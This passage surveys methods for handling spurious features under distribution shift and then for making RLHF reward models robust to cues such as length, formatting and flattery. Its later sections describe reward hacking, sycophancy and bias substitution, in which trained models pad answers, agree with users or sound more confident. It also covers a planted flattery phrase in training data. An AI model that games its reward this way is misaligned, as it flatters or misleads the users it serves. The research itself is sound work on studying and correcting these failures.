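2. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features U.
3. Correct for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

   P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

   where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on examples whose true label is 0 and 1. SFB estimates both from the stable predictor's own probabilities.
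4. Add the log-odds from the stable and unstable features, and subtract the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which both already include.

At the second hospital, yes-or-no pseudo-labels from the stable cue would have ε₀ = ε₁ = 0.75. Among cases where the unstable cue is 1, 30% have a pseudo-label of 1, so the formula gives a probability of (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.1 that the true label is 1, as before. (SFB itself uses probabilities as pseudo-labels, which changes the intermediate numbers but not the answer.) If both cues are 1, the combined log-odds are 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10, or a 25% probability that the label is 1. The combined rule is right 90% of the time, although the pseudo-labels used to train it were right only 75% of the time.

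Eastwood and colleagues prove that SFB learns the best possible classifier on these features, given enough unlabelled data, if the stable predictor's probabilities are accurate and the stable features meet three conditions. They must have the same relation to the label in the new environment, give some information about the label there, and be independent of the unstable features once the label is known. A weak stable cue is enough in principle, but it makes the correction noisier. A one-point error in the measured agreement becomes a two-point error in r if the stable cue is right 75% of the time, and a ten-point error if it is right 55% of the time.

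Independence is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed. If the unstable cue repeats the stable one in the new environment, the formula gives (1 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 1.5. SFB caps this at 1, so it treats a cue that is right 75% of the time as always right.

In some cases no algorithm could learn from unlabelled data how to use an unstable feature. Eastwood and colleagues give an example equivalent to tossing two fair coins. In one environment the label is 1 if both coins land heads, and in another it is 1 if the first lands heads and the second tails. The first coin has the same relation to the label in both environments, but the second coin's relation is reversed. The unlabelled tosses look identical in both, so they can't be used to tell which relation holds.

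Whether independence is plausible depends on the causal structure. It holds if an exposure affects a symptom only by causing a disease that produces the symptom. It fails if the exposure also causes the symptom directly, as when smoking makes people cough whether or not they are ill. SFB does not take a causal graph as input, but someone deciding whether to trust it needs to know something about the causes.

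In a simulation that met the conditions, the unstable feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. ERM reached 9.9% test accuracy, IRM 74.9% and SFB 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. SFB also reached 88.6% in a second simulation, where the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, violating the independence condition. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation was weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition may be enough. However, they chose the settings for the second simulation using a validation environment where the unstable feature's relation to the label had already reversed, and a developer might not have such an environment.

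The benefits on real images were smaller. On PACS, adjusting to the new environment added two to three points in each of the four picture styles. SFB's largest lead over ERM was on sketches, 71.8% against 65.4%, but most of that lead existed before the adjustment. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after tuning.

### Choosing features for each environment

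Zuo and Wang propose a more limited adjustment, *environment-adaptive covariate selection* (EACS), which decides only which features to use in each environment. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) It needs labelled data from many training environments:

1. For each candidate set of features, fit one predictor to the pooled training data.
2. Measure the error of every predictor in each training environment.
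3. Summarize the inputs of each environment, for instance by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
4. Train a selector that uses this summary to choose the predictor with the lowest expected error.

In a new environment, EACS calculates the summary from unlabelled inputs and applies the selector. It doesn't need to know which features are causes.

In Zuo and Wang's earlier example, C2 is the measured cause of Y, and X is a stand-in for the unmeasured cause C1. C2 and X together predict Y better than C2 alone, unless extra noise in X has a variance above 2. The variance of X is normally 3, so if only X ever becomes noisier, the selector can learn to drop X when its variance exceeds 5.

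EACS can't reverse a cue, because its predictors keep the weights they learned from the pooled data. Suppose colour has a positive weight but matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment. EACS can at best drop colour and rely on shape, which gives 75% accuracy, whereas SFB could reach 90% by reversing the colour cue.

Zuo and Wang tested the method on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Each of 730 days was an environment, and the features were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They also compared the method with a *contextual predictor*, a linear model in which every weight can vary with the summary. In a second test, they predicted the logarithm of people's income from census data, with each of 51 states and territories as an environment.

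| Method | Mean squared error, bicycle rentals | Mean squared error, log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| ICP | 47.44 | Not tested |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

ICP found no causes in any of the bicycle tests, so it predicted the same value every time. EACS had a lower error than least squares, by 3.7% on the rentals and 0.4% on incomes, though the gain on incomes is small compared with the variation between groups of states. The contextual predictor did better on the rentals, which is evidence against adjusting only by choosing features. But it can fail badly in unfamiliar environments. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of the census data with a fixed one, the contextual predictor's error in Alaska rose to 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares.

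These methods also need a batch of inputs from the new environment before they can adjust. In the bicycle test, the summary covers the whole day's weather, so a prediction for the morning would depend on measurements from the evening. EACS needs some training environments in which the unstable feature fails, because otherwise the selector cannot learn when to drop it.

Even a large batch of inputs may not be enough to identify what changed. In the example with C1 and C2, adding noise with a variance of 4 to X has the same effect on the observed inputs as adding it to the unmeasured cause C1. In both cases the variance of X rises to 7, and its relation to C2 stays the same. The errors below follow from the equations and are for predictors fitted before the change.

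| Where the noise enters | Error using C2 alone | Error using C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2.5 |
| C1 | 6 | 2.5 |

A selector should remove X in the first case and keep it in the second, but if it receives only the inputs, it has to make the same choice in both. Choosing correctly would require some labels from the new environment or outside knowledge of what changed.

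## Spurious cues in reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice of methods when they teach a model what people want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, usually through the formula

P(people prefer y1 to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

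where x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the answers, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

A reward model can use any cue that predicts people's choices. In the roughly 700,000 comparisons used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), people preferred the longer answer about 60% of the time, so a model could be right that often just by measuring length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that annotators associate length with thoroughness and may favour answers that flatter them. But people don't want padding or agreement with their mistakes. Formatting is a similar cue. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

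A language model in training changes its answers to get higher scores from the reward model, whereas photos of cows don't change in response to a classifier. A slight bias toward length in the reward model can therefore lead to very long answers. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji and colleagues, treats distribution shift as an alignment problem because a system may remain competent in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. It groups the remedies by whether they change the training objective or broaden the training data. IRM is in the first group, alongside ERM, distributionally robust optimization and REx. The survey describes IRM as an extension of ICP to inputs whose variables have no clear causal meaning. Methods for reward models fall into much the same two groups.

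### A penalty on a named attribute

Wang and colleagues change the objective. In their causal diagram, an annotator's choice depends on the true quality of the answer and also directly on a spurious factor Z, such as length. They want the score to be counterfactually invariant to Z and, like Veitch and colleagues, enforce a necessary condition for this, that the score is independent of Z. They sort the answers into bins by Z and minimize

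preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′), summed over pairs of bins,

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much two distributions differ. A conditional version compares the bins separately among preferred and rejected answers.

To test this on flattery, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained language models with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

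The conditional penalty probably did better because the phrase was correlated with correctness, just as genre is correlated with ratings when some film genres get higher ratings. The preferred answers were the correct ones, so 80% of the answers with the phrase were correct, compared with 20% of those without it. The unconditional penalty would therefore penalize even a reward model that scored only correctness. The same problem arises with length whenever longer answers really are better on average.

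In these prompts the user suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but it doesn't test whether the model would contradict a user who is wrong.

The conditional penalty did not always work better. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained review classifiers on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. For Yelp reviews that mention price, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 99.0% and reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5, where zero means no bias. For film reviews that mention music, it reduced bias from 13.5 to 2.9 but lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on those reviews to 88.4% but reduced bias only to 9.5. A developer would therefore have to test both versions, even after naming the attribute.

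### Answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues change the data instead, and their method, RRM, does not require anyone to name an attribute. Their causal graph separates a signal S, which depends on the prompt and the answers, from an artifact A, which depends only on the answers. Length, bold type and stock opening phrases are all artifacts. We can't always tell from ordinary training data whether A influences people's choices, because if S and A are perfectly correlated, either one could explain the choices.

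RRM therefore adds comparisons that include answers to other prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. A long answer wins under its own prompt but loses under a different one, so length is much less useful for predicting the winner. Liu and colleagues kept only the added comparisons whose outcomes an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, which brought the training set to 2.4 million examples.

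On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a language model. With RRM, the language model's win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. But ODIN, an earlier method that only separates length from quality, reached 48.3%, so most of the gain may have come from correcting for length bias, which developers already knew about.

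An experiment with a planted cue gives better evidence that RRM can handle other artifacts. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred training answers. When the reward models picked the best of 8 or 64 candidate answers, RRM chose answers with this phrase less often than the ordinary model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that adding answers from other prompts is effective.

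Because agreeing with an opinion the user has just stated depends on the prompt, RRM's graph counts this kind of flattery as part of the signal. The added comparisons rank a flattering answer above an off-topic one, and none of them trains the reward model to penalize the flattery.

### Answers altered in one respect

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make more detailed causal assumptions. They divide an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, and assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Their method, Crome, uses a large language model to list the causal attributes and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

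Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs could still teach the reward model to like length. Crome therefore shows pairs of answers under an unrelated question as well, and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, each tie adds

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the training loss, which is lowest when Δ = 0. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that Srivastava and colleagues built on the language model Gemma-2-9B and trained to compare two answers side by side.

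| Training method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM using three base models and two types of reward model. Crome had a higher average score in all six combinations, but it did worse on difficult chat questions in three. On a benchmark of inputs rewritten without changing their meaning, the Gemma-2-9B version of Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting.

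Some of the improvement probably comes from knowledge encoded in the model that writes the altered answers. Crome's average lead over RRM was 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them and 2.6 points when the weaker Gemma-3-27B did. Including tied pairs also seems to help, because every version of Crome that included them did better than one trained without them.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute does not affect the spurious ones. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails in real text, which is one reason for using unrelated questions.

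### What plays the part of an environment

Wang and colleagues' bins act as environments, and the altered comparisons in RRM and Crome act as artificial ones. None of these methods compares data from several hospitals or countries. Requiring the same scores in each bin is a form of marginal invariance, whereas IRM would require the same score to imply the same probability of being preferred in every bin. Srivastava and colleagues assume that if a different annotator or answer generator repeated the whole process, the causal attributes would determine the reward in the same way, but the spurious correlations might change.

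*Against All Likelihood* (2026) applies IRM to language models by treating each environment as the result of an "admissible transformation" of the learning problem. Someone still has to decide which transformations are admissible. Changing an answer's tone may be harmless for a chemistry question but not for a request for a condolence letter.

When groups of annotators serve as the environments, length is a stable cue if every group prefers long answers to the same degree. In that case, only a judgement about what people ought to reward makes length spurious.

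### Who decides what is spurious

Wang and colleagues leave that judgement to the developer, who names Z. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that developers can't anticipate every cue a language model might exploit. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only the first. A second network learns to predict people's choices from the other part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

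This arrangement removes useful information from the part that the reward ignores, but it doesn't ensure that the part the reward uses is free of spurious cues. If annotators favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so including it in the part the reward uses lowers the training loss. CausalRM limits how much information that part can carry, which may discourage weak cues. Yang and colleagues report lower sensitivity to length and flattery, but their objective doesn't guarantee this when the cue strongly predicts annotators' choices.

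*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats whatever reflects the prompt's intent as causal. The method trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, and uses the reconstruction error as an extra signal in training the reward model. The decoder ranked original answers above stylistic rewrites in up to 87.7% of cases, but distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones no better than chance, so it seems to measure relevance rather than quality. A refusal to help with a harmful request can also score as off-topic, so the method switches the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the annotators' choice. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

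| Method | What the developer supplies | What the method treats as spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A named attribute | That attribute |
| RRM | Answers to other prompts | Whatever does not depend on the prompt |
| Crome | A language model that lists causal attributes | Everything not on the list |
| CausalRM | Only the comparisons | Whatever does not help to predict people's choices |
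| Lu and colleagues | Several answers to each prompt | Whatever does not help to reconstruct the prompt |

A reward model's decisions are easier to inspect when its criteria are written down. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that combines scores on the items of a written rubric. In one test, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution that guided the preference labels discourages sycophancy. Because sycophancy was an item in the rubric, the researchers could see the problem and force the weight to be zero or negative. A bias that depends on information outside the rubric is harder for such a model to learn, but also harder to spot if the model does learn it.

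### Attributes that nobody named

Removing one cue can make another one worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that length and expressed confidence are normally distributed in a language model's answers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The reward model gives each a weight of 1. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, here at strength 1, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward:

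length: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

confidence: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

If the developer removes length from the reward, length shifts by −0.5, so the answers get shorter, as intended. But confidence shifts by 1, twice as much as before, even though its weight in the reward has not changed.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this pattern in practice. They trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty was the likely cause. The demonstration used only one language model and one reward model, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

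Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because the language model will later write answers that are not in the set. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. Gains on RewardBench are therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a bias. It is more informative to test the answers that a reward model selects or trains a language model to write, provided that the test covers several possible biases at once.

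*HARVE* (2026) introduces a broader test set of 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and reports severe failures on some patterns across eight reward models. Its proposed fix removes the directions associated with selected patterns from the reward model's final weights, without retraining. Like the repairs to the last layer of an image classifier, this method needs examples of each pattern, so it can't target a pattern that nobody has noticed.

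### Whether larger models rely less on these cues

Wang and colleagues argue that neither more data nor a larger model will remove a bias that is present in the labels. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound for such biases, since if annotators like flattery, a model that predicts their preferences more accurately will still favor it. A larger model might do better where annotators reward quality and the cue is only a shortcut.

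*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could judge correctly when the user suggested no answer. The user's suggestion significantly swayed all five, although four recent models did much better than an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. These models differ in more than size, so the available evidence doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The results of Srivastava and colleagues allow an indirect comparison of model sizes within the Gemma-2 family. If larger models relied less on artifacts, RRM should help them less. For reward models that compare answers side by side, RRM raised average accuracy by 12.5 points with the 2-billion-parameter version and by only 1.3 with the 9-billion-parameter version. But for those that score each answer separately, it added 1.4 points with the smaller version and 4.3 with the larger.
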